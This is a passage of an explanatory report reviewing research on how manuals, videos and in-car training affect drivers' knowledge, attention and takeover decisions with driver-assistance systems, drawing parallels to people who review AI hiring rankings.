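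IIHS worried mainly about too little trust, because drivers who distrust a feature such as lane-departure warning may switch it off and lose its protection. Buyers who knew more about the features trusted them more. With a Level 2 system, too much trust can be just as dangerous. DeGuzman and Donmez found that owners who had asked dealership staff about adaptive cruise control trusted it more than those who had not. The higher trust is good if the staff explained the system's limits, but the AAA Foundation figures suggest they seldom do.

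### What the manuals contain

The missing warnings are usually somewhere in the manual. SAE's standard for adaptive cruise control, as summarised by the National Academies, requires the manual or operating instructions to at least tell drivers if the system does not respond to stationary vehicles, what the limits of its braking are, and that it may lose track of the vehicle ahead on a curve. A manufacturer can meet this standard even if no customer reads the warnings.

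Finding and understanding the relevant page takes some effort. Manuals often run to 300–500 pages, and Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues (2021) found that the text of manuals for driver-assistance systems was far harder to read than guidelines recommend. A manual can therefore be complete and accurate but still fail to inform an ordinary driver.

The National Academies reviewed websites, brochures, videos and manuals from a range of organisations. Nearly all explained what the features were for and how they worked, but only around half covered limitations or the driver's responsibilities. Of the materials on adaptive cruise control, 56% contained something that could confuse readers. One example was the statement that the system keeps the car at "a safe distance", but the safe distance depends on conditions such as whether the road is wet. Very few materials let people test what they had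 learned.

Many of these sources also sent readers back to the manual for details. A UN regulation drafted in 2024 for systems that help control the car would require manufacturers to provide free, easily accessible information beyond the manual, such as videos, on topics including the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities. Like Article 13 of the AI Act, it regulates what the manufacturer provides, not what the user learns.

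### What people learn when they do read

Manuals can teach people a lot under favourable conditions. McDonald, Reyes and colleagues (2017), in *Driver Understanding of ADAS and Evolving Consumer Education*, recruited 120 drivers with little or no experience of five assistance features. They randomly assigned each driver to read a manual, ride along while an experienced driver demonstrated the features, or do both in one order or the other. Everyone took a 22-question test before and after.

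Average scores rose from 5.6 to 15.4 among those who only read the manual, and from 5.9 to 15.7 among those who only rode along. People who did both scored about 17 or 18, but their improvement was not significantly greater. Reading was about as good as a demonstration that took 40 minutes and two cars. But few owners study their manual under the conditions of this experiment, in which the researchers cut the manual down to the relevant parts, paid participants, and tested them on the same visit.

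In a 2026 experiment, researchers tried to make the manual easier to use. They gave 38 people 20 minutes to learn about four assistance features of a Mercedes E-Class. Half read the manual as a PDF. The other half asked questions of an AI assistant that searched the manual for relevant passages, answered from them and cited its sources. Both groups' scores on a multiple-choice test improved significantly, with no significant difference between the groups.

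When explaining their answers, people who had used the assistant wrote somewhat more about how the features worked together, while the PDF readers wrote more about individual controls. This might mean the assistant users understood the car better, but they did not score significantly higher on questions about how the features interact. With 19 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

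The assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have overtaken, so a current version would probably give better answers. But some participants struggled to think of useful questions, and a better model would only partly solve that. A driver who has never considered whether the car can detect a stationary lorry is unlikely to ask about it. The experiment also didn't test whether people would use the assistant without being paid. Its main advantage over a 400-page PDF may be that people are more willing to use it.

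### Why better knowledge may not produce better decisions

Two experiments from 2019 seem to conflict on whether manuals help people use automation. In *User Education in Automated Driving*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019) introduced 24 people to a simulated car with both a Level 2 and a Level 3 mode. One group received only basic information, another read a manual and the third used an interactive tutorial.

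The manual improved people's understanding of the modes. For example, manual readers agreed more strongly with the correct statement that the Level 3 mode would not turn on above a certain speed, averaging 6.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the basic-information group. Manual readers were also better at recognising that the Level 2 mode had no such restriction.

They also operated the car better in some respects. The researchers rated each attempt from 1 (no problem) to 5 (the participant needed help). Manual readers averaged 1.9 when switching from manual driving to the Level 3 mode, compared with 3.5 for the basic-information group. They did no better when switching from Level 3 to Level 2, where the driver has to start supervising again, averaging 3.0 against 2.8. These figures are imprecise because each group had only eight people.

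Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2019), in *Should I take over?*, studied the harder task of deciding when to take over from a partially automated car. Giving drivers manual-based information about the car's capabilities and limits did not improve their decisions.

Both results can be true because the experiments tested different abilities. Forster and colleagues asked people about fixed rules and had them operate the controls. A manual is well suited to teaching that a mode has a speed limit or that a certain button turns it on. Boelhouwer and colleagues asked drivers to decide whether the car could handle the situation in front of them, which requires judgement as well as knowledge.

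Suppose a manual says that lane centring may not work where lane markings are worn. To use that warning, a driver has to notice the markings, judge whether they are worn enough to matter, predict what the car will do and act in time. The word "may" leaves the driver to judge when to take over, which is the hardest part. Taking over whenever a listed condition appeared would make the system almost unusable, but always waiting to see what happened could mean acting too late. Reading gives people no practice in making that judgement, though structured training might.

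The manual can still be useful, because a driver who has never heard that worn markings are a problem has less reason to look for them. One experiment that found no improvement doesn't prove that manuals never improve takeovers.

A recruiter who reviews an AI's ranking of job applicants needs the same kind of judgement. The recruiter may know from the vendor's instructions that the system sometimes misreads foreign qualifications, but still has to spot the one it misread among 200 CVs. An employer could let recruiters practise on old applications with known errors and tell them which errors they missed. Drivers get no comparable practice or feedback from a manual or a short talk at a dealership.

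## Experiments that trained drivers

Researchers have tried to improve on manuals and dealers' explanations with videos, quizzes, practice on a test track and lessons about the driver's own role. Two groups, at Penn State University and the University of Toronto, have tested such training in driving simulators. The Penn State training improved drivers' knowledge, but no version led to better decisions than any other. In Toronto, one kind of training improved drivers' behavior but did not measurably improve their knowledge.

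### Three versions of a lesson

Zhang, Kim and Brennan ran two experiments for the AAA Foundation, each with 60 drivers (*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*, 2025). The training covered adaptive cruise control, lane keeping assistance (which steers only when the car starts to drift out of its lane) and a Level 2 system.

In the first experiment, everyone watched a video about what the features do, how to turn them on and off, and where they may fail, such as in fog or where lane markings have faded. Twenty people got only this basic training. Another 20 saw an extra part about drivers' own failings, such as trusting the system too much or assuming it is safe to use a phone. The remaining 20 got feedback when they took a knowledge test before the video. The software marked their answers and showed the correct ones, and an experimenter explained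 their mistakes.

After the video, everyone took the same test again. Average scores before and after were:

| Training | Adaptive cruise control | Lane keeping assistance | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 70% → 82% | 81% → 87% | 60% → 75% |
| Basic plus driver issues | 75% → 86% | 80% → 90% | 65% → 76% |
| Basic plus feedback | 62% → 91% | 80% → 92% | 64% → 80% |

Eight of the nine gains were statistically significant; the exception was lane keeping assistance after basic training. The feedback group improved most, mainly because of its large gain on adaptive cruise control. The type of training accounted for about 7% of the variation in improvement (η² = 0.07).

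The feedback group's result probably overstates how well the method works. Its members had seen the right answers to the same questions they answered again after the video, so some may have remembered them. They also started with the lowest score on adaptive cruise control, so they had the most room to improve. An online compliance course that corrects people's answers and then lets them retake the same quiz has the same weakness.

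### Deciding when to switch off

The drivers then drove through nine simulator scenarios of up to two minutes each. They were to turn on the feature named in the on-screen instructions and turn it off when they thought it had reached its limits. They could turn it back on afterwards. Zhang and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the driver switched the feature off where it would not work reliably, or left it on where it would.

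The three groups made the correct decision 68% to 72% of the time and did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed. Drivers who switched off the automation after a limitation had begun took an average of 9.8 seconds with basic training, 10.5 with the lesson on driver issues and 11.1 with feedback. The type of training accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in reaction time. At 55 miles an hour, a car covers nearly 250 metres in ten seconds.

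Drivers' decisions depended much more on the situation than on the lesson. In heavy traffic 98% of drivers decided correctly, but only 48% did so where the lane lines had faded and 43% in a dark tunnel. Most people would brake for slow traffic without any training, but a driver has little reason to switch off cruise control in a tunnel unless someone has explained that it may not work well in dim light. Everyone in the experiment had just learned about such limits, yet fewer than half acted on that knowledge in the tunnel.

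None of the systems failed in this experiment. Drivers who left cruise control on in the tunnel saw it work perfectly, and a few participants said afterwards that they had left a feature on because they saw nothing go wrong. A driver who did so while watching the road closely might have been quite safe, but the researchers still counted the decision as wrong. The measure shows whether drivers applied a rule, which is only loosely related to whether they would have crashed. Zhang and colleagues point out that real drivers may behave in the same way, because they learn to trust a system outside its stated limits when they see it work there.

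The one apparent benefit of the lesson on driver issues was a steadier lane position. The standard deviation was 1.17 feet for drivers who received the lesson, against 1.46 for the feedback group and 1.38 for the basic group, though the difference from the basic group was borderline. Steadier steering may indicate more careful driving, but it isn't evidence that these drivers were better at noticing when the system needed help.

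### Practice in a real car

For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues put 60 other drivers into four groups of 15. Two groups watched videos, and one of them also answered questions about filmed situations. The other two learned in a Hyundai Elantra on a one-mile test track, one as passengers during a demonstration and the other by driving. Both track groups encountered a sharp curve and a mock work zone where barrels hid the lane lines. The instructor told them about the other limitations.

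Training in the car raised knowledge more than training by video, but the effect was small (η² = 0.03). The gap was clearest between the two groups that only watched, whose scores on the Level 2 system rose from 79% to 96% in the car and from 74% to 81% with the video.

Again, better knowledge did not lead to better decisions. Across the nine simulator scenarios, the two video groups decided correctly in 71% and 70% of cases, and the two in-car groups in 67% and 68%. In the hardest scenario, a vehicle ahead hid the lane line that lane keeping assistance relies on, and 10 of the 60 drivers responded correctly.

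There were 28 collisions in 540 trials. Twelve happened on a sharp curve with adaptive cruise control on, mostly because drivers failed to anticipate the curve or did not realise that the system wouldn't slow down enough for it, even though their training had covered this limitation.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that in-car training may help most in situations like the ones people practised, while videos may prepare them for a wider range. Their results offer mixed support for the first idea. On a sharp curve with the Level 2 system, 29 of the 30 people trained in the car decided correctly, compared with 23 of the 30 trained by video. But on a sharp curve with adaptive cruise control alone, the figures were 18 and 19, and in the construction zone they were 18 and 17. The video groups did better in the tunnel, fog and rain, which the in-car groups had only heard described. None of these differences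 was statistically significant, so the idea is a reasonable hypothesis that still needs testing.

Hands-on practice may even have slowed people down. Drivers who had practised in the car took 9.8 seconds to respond to the limits of adaptive cruise control, while those who had watched a demonstration in the car took 5.6 seconds. The drivers who had practised also trusted the systems less. Perhaps learning an unfamiliar system in an unfamiliar car left them less certain of what to do. The result may also be due to chance, since the researchers made dozens of comparisons and a few would probably look significant even if training had no effect.

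### What 60 drivers could not reveal

The biggest weakness of both experiments is that they had no untrained drivers for comparison. If untrained drivers would have made the right decision 50% of the time, all the lessons worked well, and about equally. If untrained drivers would also have made it 70% of the time, none of the lessons helped. The results are consistent with either possibility, so they are evidence against any extra benefit from feedback, warnings about driver error or time in a car, but not against training itself.

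The samples were also small. In the first experiment, each driver made eight decisions that the researchers compared between groups, and got about 70% of them right. Chance alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. With 20 people per group, the experiment had the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 15 points, which means one lesson would have had to leave drivers making about half as many errors as another. An improvement from 70% to 77% would matter on real roads, but the experiment would have missed it roughly three times out of four.

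The second experiment is a little more informative about how in-car training compares with video, because it compared 30 people trained in cars with 30 trained by video. The in-car groups did three points worse overall, with a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. In-car training could therefore be up to about five points better than video, but a large advantage is unlikely.

### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

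Most driver training starts from the owner's manual and its list of situations where the system may fail. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023), a Toronto doctoral thesis supervised by Birsen Donmez, questions that approach because the list is long and drivers tend to forget limitations they never encounter. An earlier survey of owners and non-owners by DeGuzman and Donmez also gave reason to doubt it. Knowledge of what the systems can and cannot do was related to trust among people who had never used them, but among owners it had no significant relationship with trust or with willingness to do other things while driving.

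DeGuzman compared two approaches. *Limitation-focused training* teaches drivers the situations in which a system fails. Its video covered 20 situations in which adaptive cruise control may not work and 21 for lane keeping assistance, each with a picture.

*Responsibility-focused training* teaches users that they remain responsible for watching and acting, without listing every failure. The video showed only two situations, each twice. In the first, a driver looked down at a phone, a slower vehicle cut in, and the car hit it. The scene then repeated with the driver watching the road and braking in time. In the second, the car drifted out of its lane where markings were missing, again first with an inattentive driver and then with an attentive one.

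Both videos lasted about eight minutes and began by explaining how the sensors work. The responsibility-focused video therefore taught some limitations, but spent most of its time on what the driver should do about them.

### Better judgement or more caution

DeGuzman first tested the videos online with 62 people, about half of whom had used both features at least five times. The participants watched 16 dashcam clips and described what they would do in each if the two features were on. The driver would need to take over in eight of the clips, and the systems should have been able to handle the rest.

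Counting how often people take over in the dangerous clips isn't enough to measure what they learned. Someone who decides to take over in every clip gets a perfect score on the dangerous ones without having learned to recognise them. Signal-detection theory, a standard method for studying how people tell one kind of situation from another, deals with this by using two numbers:

- *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a person distinguishes situations that need a takeover from those that don't. A value of 0 means that they do no better than chance.
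- *Bias*, written c, measures their general inclination. In this study, a negative value means that they lean towards taking over, whatever the situation.

Both come from the hit rate H, the share of dangerous situations in which the person takes over, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of safe situations in which they take over unnecessarily:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 20% becomes about −0.84.

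Suppose that a driver takes over in 60% of dangerous situations and 20% of safe ones before training. The table compares two ways in which the driver might change:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| After learning which situations are dangerous | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| After becoming warier of everything | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |

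Both kinds of training raise the hit rate to 80%, so a test that included only dangerous situations would show no difference between them. But the d′ of the driver in the second row has nearly doubled, with little change in bias. The driver in the third row takes over more readily but is no better at distinguishing dangerous situations from safe ones. If half of all situations are dangerous, that driver makes the right choice 70% of the time, the same as before training.

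Extra wariness may be worthwhile when a missed danger can kill someone and an unnecessary takeover takes only a moment's effort. It is harder to justify for recruiters, whose needless overrides can deprive good applicants of an interview. An employer that plants errors to test recruiters should therefore also count how often they reject correct rankings, because otherwise a course that only made them suspicious would appear to work.

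### Results of the online comparison

Neither video produced better sensitivity than the other. People who had never used the systems became better at distinguishing the two kinds of clip after training, and the improvement remained when DeGuzman retested them four to nine weeks later. Experienced users did not improve significantly, perhaps because they already knew much of the material. The study had no untrained group, so some of the novices' improvement may have come from seeing the same 16 clips again, although they never learned whether their answers were correct.

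The videos differed more clearly in their effect on bias. Both made people more inclined to take over. The limitation-focused video had a stronger effect immediately after training, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The limitation-focused group also trusted the systems less in situations where the systems should have worked, which suggests that the long list of failures had partly made people warier in general.

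The list may also have discouraged some people from using the systems. Immediately after the limitation-focused video, 44% of people without experience had become less interested in using them, compared with 13% in each of the other groups. The groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant, but two of these people said in interviews that they would not use the systems. Whether this is a drawback depends on how much the systems improve safety when people use them properly.

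Learning a system's limits can also make drivers more willing to do distracting things. After training, 31% of the 62 people said they would do fewer distracting things while using the systems, but nine (15%) said they would do more. Two novices who had watched the limitation-focused video said they now knew where the systems would not work, so they would feel more comfortable doing something else the rest of the time. One called this a "green light, metaphorically". Their conclusion follows fairly logically from a list of exceptions, but it is dangerous for a Level 2 driver because no such list is complete.

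### The simulator study with attention alerts

People's answers in a video call may not match how they drive, so DeGuzman next tested 40 drivers in a simulator. Thirteen had watched the limitation-focused video, 13 the responsibility-focused video, and 14 had no training beyond learning to operate the controls. The untrained group makes this study more informative than the Penn State experiments about whether training helps at all.

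Every driver also had attention alerts based on those in some existing cars. An eye tracker registered when they looked away from the road. After three seconds a red eye symbol appeared, and after four seconds the car started beeping. The experiment tested whether training would add any benefit beyond the alerts.

The drivers had a reason to look away from the road, because a tablet beside the wheel offered a task much like searching for a song, and they believed that a small bonus depended on both their driving and their performance on the tablet. Each driver faced eight events in which the car had to slow down, and in four of them the cruise control could not brake hard enough to avoid a collision. Half of the events involved a vehicle changing lanes, which both videos had covered, and the rest involved vehicles braking ahead, which neither video had covered.

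Only the responsibility-focused video had clear benefits. The main results were:

- **Long glances before an event.** In the 20 seconds before there was any hint of trouble, the responsibility-focused group looked at the tablet for three seconds or longer 75% less often than the untrained group (95% confidence interval: 35% to 90% less). The figure was 65% less than in the limitation-focused group (4% to 87%).
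- **Long glances as an event developed.** Once the first clues were visible, such as a car closing in on a slow truck, the responsibility-focused group's rate of long glances was 84% lower than the untrained group's (41% to 96%).
- **Takeover time.** When drivers took over, those in the responsibility-focused group did so earlier than those in the limitation-focused group (p < 0.001) and the untrained group (p = 0.04). This held for both kinds of event, including the kind that the videos had not covered.
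- **Preparation.** In the lane-change events, the responsibility-focused group had 4.7 times the odds of the untrained group of acting early or getting ready to, for example by moving a foot towards the brake. The confidence interval was wide, from 1.6 to 13.8.

The limitation-focused group did no better than the untrained group on measures of attention or takeover.

These are impressive results for an eight-minute video, but the study found no effect on several measures that are closer to safety. Training did not change whether drivers took over, which they did in about 86% of events. It also did not significantly change the smallest gap, in seconds, between their car and the vehicle ahead. If earlier takeovers had made the drivers much safer, that gap should have grown. There were only 16 collisions, too few for DeGuzman to analyse separately.

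Even the improvement in attention was partial. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they looked at the tablet for two seconds or more, and research on ordinary driving links glances of over two seconds to a higher risk of crashes and near-crashes. The visual warning also failed to appear in about 39% of the cases where it should have, so training might add less to a more reliable system. With only 13 people in a group, a few drivers prone to staring at the tablet could have strongly influenced the results.

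### Do the two programmes conflict?

The Penn State lesson on driver issues covered much of the same material as the responsibility-focused video, but did not improve drivers' decisions. One reason may be that drivers at Penn State received the warnings as bullet points on top of a full list of limitations. In Toronto, the warnings largely replaced the list, and drivers saw a crash caused by someone looking at a phone.

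The researchers also measured different things. The Penn State drivers had no other task to distract them, so their lesson could do little to improve their attention. They had to recognise a limitation and switch the system off even if it seemed to be working. The Toronto drivers had to stop looking at a tablet and respond to traffic that was visibly becoming dangerous. A reminder of one's duty could plausibly help with the Toronto task but not the Penn State one.

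In Toronto, the responsibility-focused group paid better attention, but the three groups did not differ significantly on a knowledge test at the end, when even the untrained drivers had experienced the systems' limits. At Penn State, the groups that knew more did not make better decisions.

Knowing a system's limits can still help drivers. DeGuzman cites a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, in which drivers who knew that adaptive cruise control does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one. Knowing about a specific danger probably helps when that danger appears, but drivers cannot know which of 41 listed situations they will meet. A combined approach might work best, and DeGuzman recommends testing one. In another simulator study that DeGuzman describes, Zheng and colleagues added information about the driver's role to ordinary training on limits.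 People then used and trusted adaptive cruise control more, which is a benefit only if they also kept watching the road.

The Toronto results suggest that a course for people who oversee AI should cover more than known failure types. It could also describe a case in which a reviewer approved a wrong output without opening the file, and what happened to the person affected. But reminding reviewers of their responsibility may be less effective when someone else bears the consequences.

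### Training compared with experience

In a 2022 study that DeGuzman summarises, Carney, Gaspar and Horrey tested whether drivers learn what they need simply by using the system. They followed recent buyers of cars with adaptive cruise control for six months. The owners became significantly more confident that they knew the system's limits, but their actual knowledge improved only slightly, and the improvement was not quite statistically significant.

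The researchers compared these owners with two groups who had never used adaptive cruise control, one with no training and one with training based on an owner's manual. The trained group scored highest on knowledge and responded fastest when they had to take control of the speed in a simulator. The owners came second on both measures, and the untrained group came last.

This is some of the best evidence for training, and the training was rather traditional. A lesson based on a manual had more effect than six months of driving. The result fits poorly with the Toronto simulator study, in which drivers who were taught the system's limitations did not take over faster than untrained drivers. The attention alerts that every Toronto driver had might explain the difference, since they may have given untrained drivers some of the benefit of training.

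The comparison has weaknesses. The owners had chosen to buy cars with the feature, so they may have differed from the other two groups in other ways. The trained drivers had no experience of their own with the system, so the study can't show how they would have performed after six months of seeing it work well.

On-road training can also make drivers too confident. In a study by Singer and Jenness that DeGuzman describes, people learned about a Level 2 system from a manual, a video or an on-road demonstration. The demonstration group found their training the most useful, but knew no more about the system's limitations than the other groups. When driving, they also spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. Trainees' satisfaction with a course is therefore a poor guide to how it affects their behavior.

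### Retention, real roads and crashes

Zhang and colleagues list eight earlier papers on training for driver-assistance systems and what each measured. Nearly all tested knowledge. Other common measures were how well people operated the system, how much they trusted it and how hard they found it to use. Only one paper is listed as measuring where drivers directed their attention, and none is listed as measuring how long the effects lasted or whether people had fewer crashes.

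The newer experiments only partly fill these gaps. Both Penn State experiments and the Toronto simulator study tested people in the same session as their training. In the Toronto study, the final knowledge test came one and a half to two hours after the video. Only DeGuzman's online comparison checked whether the effects of a lesson lasted, and it measured what people said they would do. Singer and Jenness observed how drivers behaved on real roads after training, as did Noble and colleagues, who found no significant difference between a manual and in-car videos in how long drivers looked away from the road. None of these studies measured whether trained drivers had fewer real crashes.

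By the online follow-up, on average about five weeks after the training, 25 people had used the systems again, but only three reported encountering one of the limitations. Retention matters because most drivers would have to remember the lesson for much longer than five weeks before they needed it.

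## Drivers who knew the limits and still crashed

Researchers at Volvo told drivers about an automated car's limits and then staged a failure after half an hour of driving. The drivers had little time to forget what they had been told, but more than a quarter of them crashed. Investigators have also described real crashes in which the driver apparently knew how the system could fail.

### An obstacle after 30 good minutes

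Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Their main result concerns the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analysed those drivers' reactions in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

Each driver supervised a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers simulated highly reliable automation with help from a safety driver in the back seat. A test leader watched the driver on video and triggered an on-screen reminder after long or repeated glances away from the road. Drivers who ignored it got a stronger one.

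After 30 minutes, the lead car suddenly changed lanes and revealed a stationary object about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead, which was a dummy car for some drivers and a rubbish bag for others. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. About 11 seconds before reaching the object, drivers could also have glimpsed it from the top of a slope before the lead car hid it again.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. None of the 21 braked, about half never began to steer, and a third never put a hand on the wheel. All but one of the 76 drivers watched the road continuously for the last two seconds.

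### Did the instructions help?

The researchers had told all 76 drivers to supervise the car continuously and to intervene whenever necessary. They emphasised the system's limits and gave examples that included objects in the lane, the kind of hazard the drivers later met. They also explained that steering or braking would override the automation.

The amount of instruction varied only between experiments. The 16 drivers in the second experiment read written instructions, while the 60 in the third had more detailed classroom training. Crashes occurred for 12 of the 45 drivers (27%) in the groups with only classroom-trained drivers and 9 of the 31 (29%) in the one group that included both kinds. These rates give no sign that classroom training worked much better than written instructions, but the comparison is crude because nearly half of the mixed group had classroom training and the groups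 differed in other ways.

These experiments show that clear, recent instructions were not enough to prevent crashes. Allowing for the small sample, the crash rate among similar drivers is probably between 19% and 39%. Like the Penn State experiments, they had no untrained group, so they can't show that instruction had no effect.

Some of the drivers might have crashed even without automation, since three seconds is not long. But a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found that drivers began to respond to hazards significantly later in hands-off Level 2 mode than in manual driving, which left them closer to a collision. Most drivers in manual mode responded proactively. The automation therefore probably contributed to at least some of the crashes on Volvo's track.

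Drivers may also have been less careful on the track than on a real road, because there was no other traffic, they knew they were in a study, and a member of the research team was in the car. However, they hit the dummy car just as often as the rubbish bag, which a driver might reasonably decide not to swerve for.

### Waiting for the car to act

After the drive, 95% of those who had crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them that it might not. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch. They argue that supervision depends on understanding the need to act, and that drivers can look at a threat with both hands on the wheel without realizing they need to act. After half an hour of smooth driving, the drivers presumably expected more of the same, despite the warning.

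Alternatively, some drivers may never have absorbed the instructions. If so, better teaching might have helped, for example by letting them feel the car fail to brake for an obstacle. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a driver who can recite a limit but does not expect to encounter it will behave much like one who never learned it.

The drivers also rated how far they had trusted the automation to handle the obstacle. The ratings were strongly associated with crashing, unlike the type of obstacle or a requirement to keep hands on the wheel:

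| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Rubbish bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| Hands on wheel required | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Hands on wheel not required | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| High trust | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed visible surprise at about the same time, roughly seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. But the typical high-trust driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching it, and the typical low-trust driver 1.9 seconds before. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that 0.8-second difference. The high-trust drivers seem to have noticed that something was wrong as early as the others but waited longer to steer.

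Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on *looming*, the way an object appears to expand as a car approaches it. A person driving manually steers or brakes when an obstacle looms more than expected. Someone who expects the car to brake will tolerate more looming before acting, because the obstacle should look close just before the car responds. They cite an earlier study in which adaptive cruise control failed without warning. Drivers using it braked later for a slowing vehicle ahead than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect their car to respond.

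The trust ratings are weaker evidence than they appear in the table, because drivers gave them after the event. Drivers may have explained hitting a dummy car by saying they trusted the automation, or concluded after swerving in time that they never had. Trust also doesn't fully explain the crashes, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object.

The problem of expectation probably applies to AI oversight too. A recruiter who sees a strong applicant near the bottom of a ranking may assume that the system has found a weakness in the CV, even after taking a course on how such systems fail. The recruiter has more time than a driver, but that helps only if something prompts them to doubt the ranking.

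### The half hour before the crash

Although the drivers were looking at the road when they crashed, many had not been watching it closely before. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, studied how 54 of the drivers had behaved during the whole drive. Three patterns were associated with a higher risk of crashing:

- looking at the road ahead relatively little
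- keeping the gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road
- responding slowly to attention reminders

The first was the most common, and Pipkorn and colleagues report it in 70% of the drivers who crashed. The second is more surprising, because a supervisor who checks only where the driver is facing would probably mistake a fixed stare for attention, when the driver may be thinking about something else.

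An algorithm that combined all three patterns was very good at identifying which drivers had crashed. It might be less accurate for new drivers, since a pattern that fits 54 people may not hold for others. Tivesten and colleagues suggest that cars with eye trackers could use it to detect disengaged drivers and limit or turn off the automation.

These findings make it harder to attribute the crashes to expectation alone. Drivers who expect the car to cope have less reason to watch the road, and those who watch it less have fewer chances to notice anything that might change their minds. Training could in principle break this cycle by changing either what drivers expect or how much they watch the road. In Volvo's experiments, though, drivers received both instructions and reminders, and 28% still crashed even though the reminders kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel.

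### Hands on the wheel

Carmakers often require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, a rule that is easy to teach. In Volvo's third experiment, half of the drivers had to follow it, and nearly all did. Pipkorn and colleagues found that these drivers steered no earlier than those who could take their hands off. The typical driver under the rule began to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

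Holding the wheel may matter more when the car makes a sudden steering error. Pipkorn and colleagues note that a driver who is already doing so might counter-steer by reflex. They also cite a study in which drivers who ignored visual reminders then had to hold the wheel, and were more successful at correcting a car that had drifted out of its lane without warning.

In an emergency on a curve, drivers may have almost no time to reach the wheel and pedals. Loeb, Vo-Phamhi and colleagues (2021, *Vehicle Automation Emergency Scenario*) put 60 teenagers, adults and older people in a simulated Level 2 car. On a two-way curved road, the automation reached its limits and issued a request to intervene 2.2 seconds before a collision. Only 12% of drivers had their hands on the wheel at that moment, and 64% had a foot near the pedals. Everyone who reacted within 0.65 seconds avoided the crash, and everyone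 who took longer than 0.9 seconds crashed.

People have drawn opposite conclusions about training from this study. In CHOP's *Human Factors and Emergency Autonomous Vehicle Takeover* (2021), a summary from the Philadelphia children's hospital where the researchers worked, Loeb suggests that drivers may need additional training. FAAC, a simulator company, argues in its blog post *Exploring Driver Disengagement During AV/ADAS Operation* that simple education won't be enough. According to FAAC, the researchers told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility just before the drive, and 53% crashed. Neither the briefing nor the crash rate appears in the paper's abstract, so both are weaker evidence than the reaction times.

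Knowing what to do doesn't help a driver much when they have so little time to react and their hands are in their lap. Training could still help if it persuaded drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

### Training that contradicted the car

A Virginia Tech experiment tested whether what people hear about a system affects how they supervise it. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, studied 96 drivers for the regulator NHTSA. They modified an Infiniti's steering assistance to run at either high or low capability, and gave drivers training that described the system as either highly capable or limited. The description matched the car for two of the four groups. Of the other two, one expected too much of the car and one expected too little.

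People first drove on public roads and then on a test track, where the researchers asked them to text or watch a video during parts of the drive. Midway through the track session, either the steering assistance unexpectedly failed and the car began to leave its lane, or a slow vehicle suddenly came into view ahead.

On public roads, drivers whose training had described the system as highly capable were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whichever version of the car they had. They were also more likely to have their hands off just before the surprise. This is good evidence that training can change how people supervise a system, and that praising the system can make them supervise it worse. A vendor's course that dwells on an AI system's accuracy could plausibly have the same effect on the people who oversee it.

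The training had no detectable effect on how quickly drivers responded to the surprise, which agrees with Volvo's finding that hands on the wheel did not lead to earlier steering. However, the 96 drivers were divided among four groups and two kinds of emergency, an average of 12 per combination, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Like Volvo's, it had no untrained group. Several drivers in every group did not brake for the slow vehicle and relied on adaptive cruise control instead.

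The surprise itself had a clearer effect. Afterwards, drivers in all groups were more likely to have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and they paid less attention to the video and the texts. Their stated trust in the system did not change significantly. Russell and colleagues observed them only for the rest of the session, so the effect may have worn off within days. Still, the result suggests that people can learn something from experiencing a failure that they don't learn from a description. A carmaker can't safely arrange a near-miss for every customer, but planted errors could give a recruiter a similar experience without harming anyone.

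### A driver who knew the exact spot

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, knew his car's weakness in more detail than a course could have taught him. On 23 March 2018, he was driving a Tesla Model X through Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. Where an exit lane splits from the highway, the car steered into the paved area between the lanes and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Huang died in hospital.

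According to KQED's *Apple engineer killed in Tesla crash had previously complained about Autopilot*, Huang had told his wife that the car would veer towards that same barrier in the mornings. He had also told his brother, and had talked with a friend who owned the same model about how a software update had affected the steering. This account comes from the lawyer for Huang's family, who were suing Tesla, so it isn't impartial.

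But the car's records support it. Fox Business' *Tesla driver in fatal crash had reported problems before with 'Autopilot' feature* reports that Huang had corrected the steering on earlier trips after Autopilot turned towards the area. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* describes one such correction, made only days before the crash.

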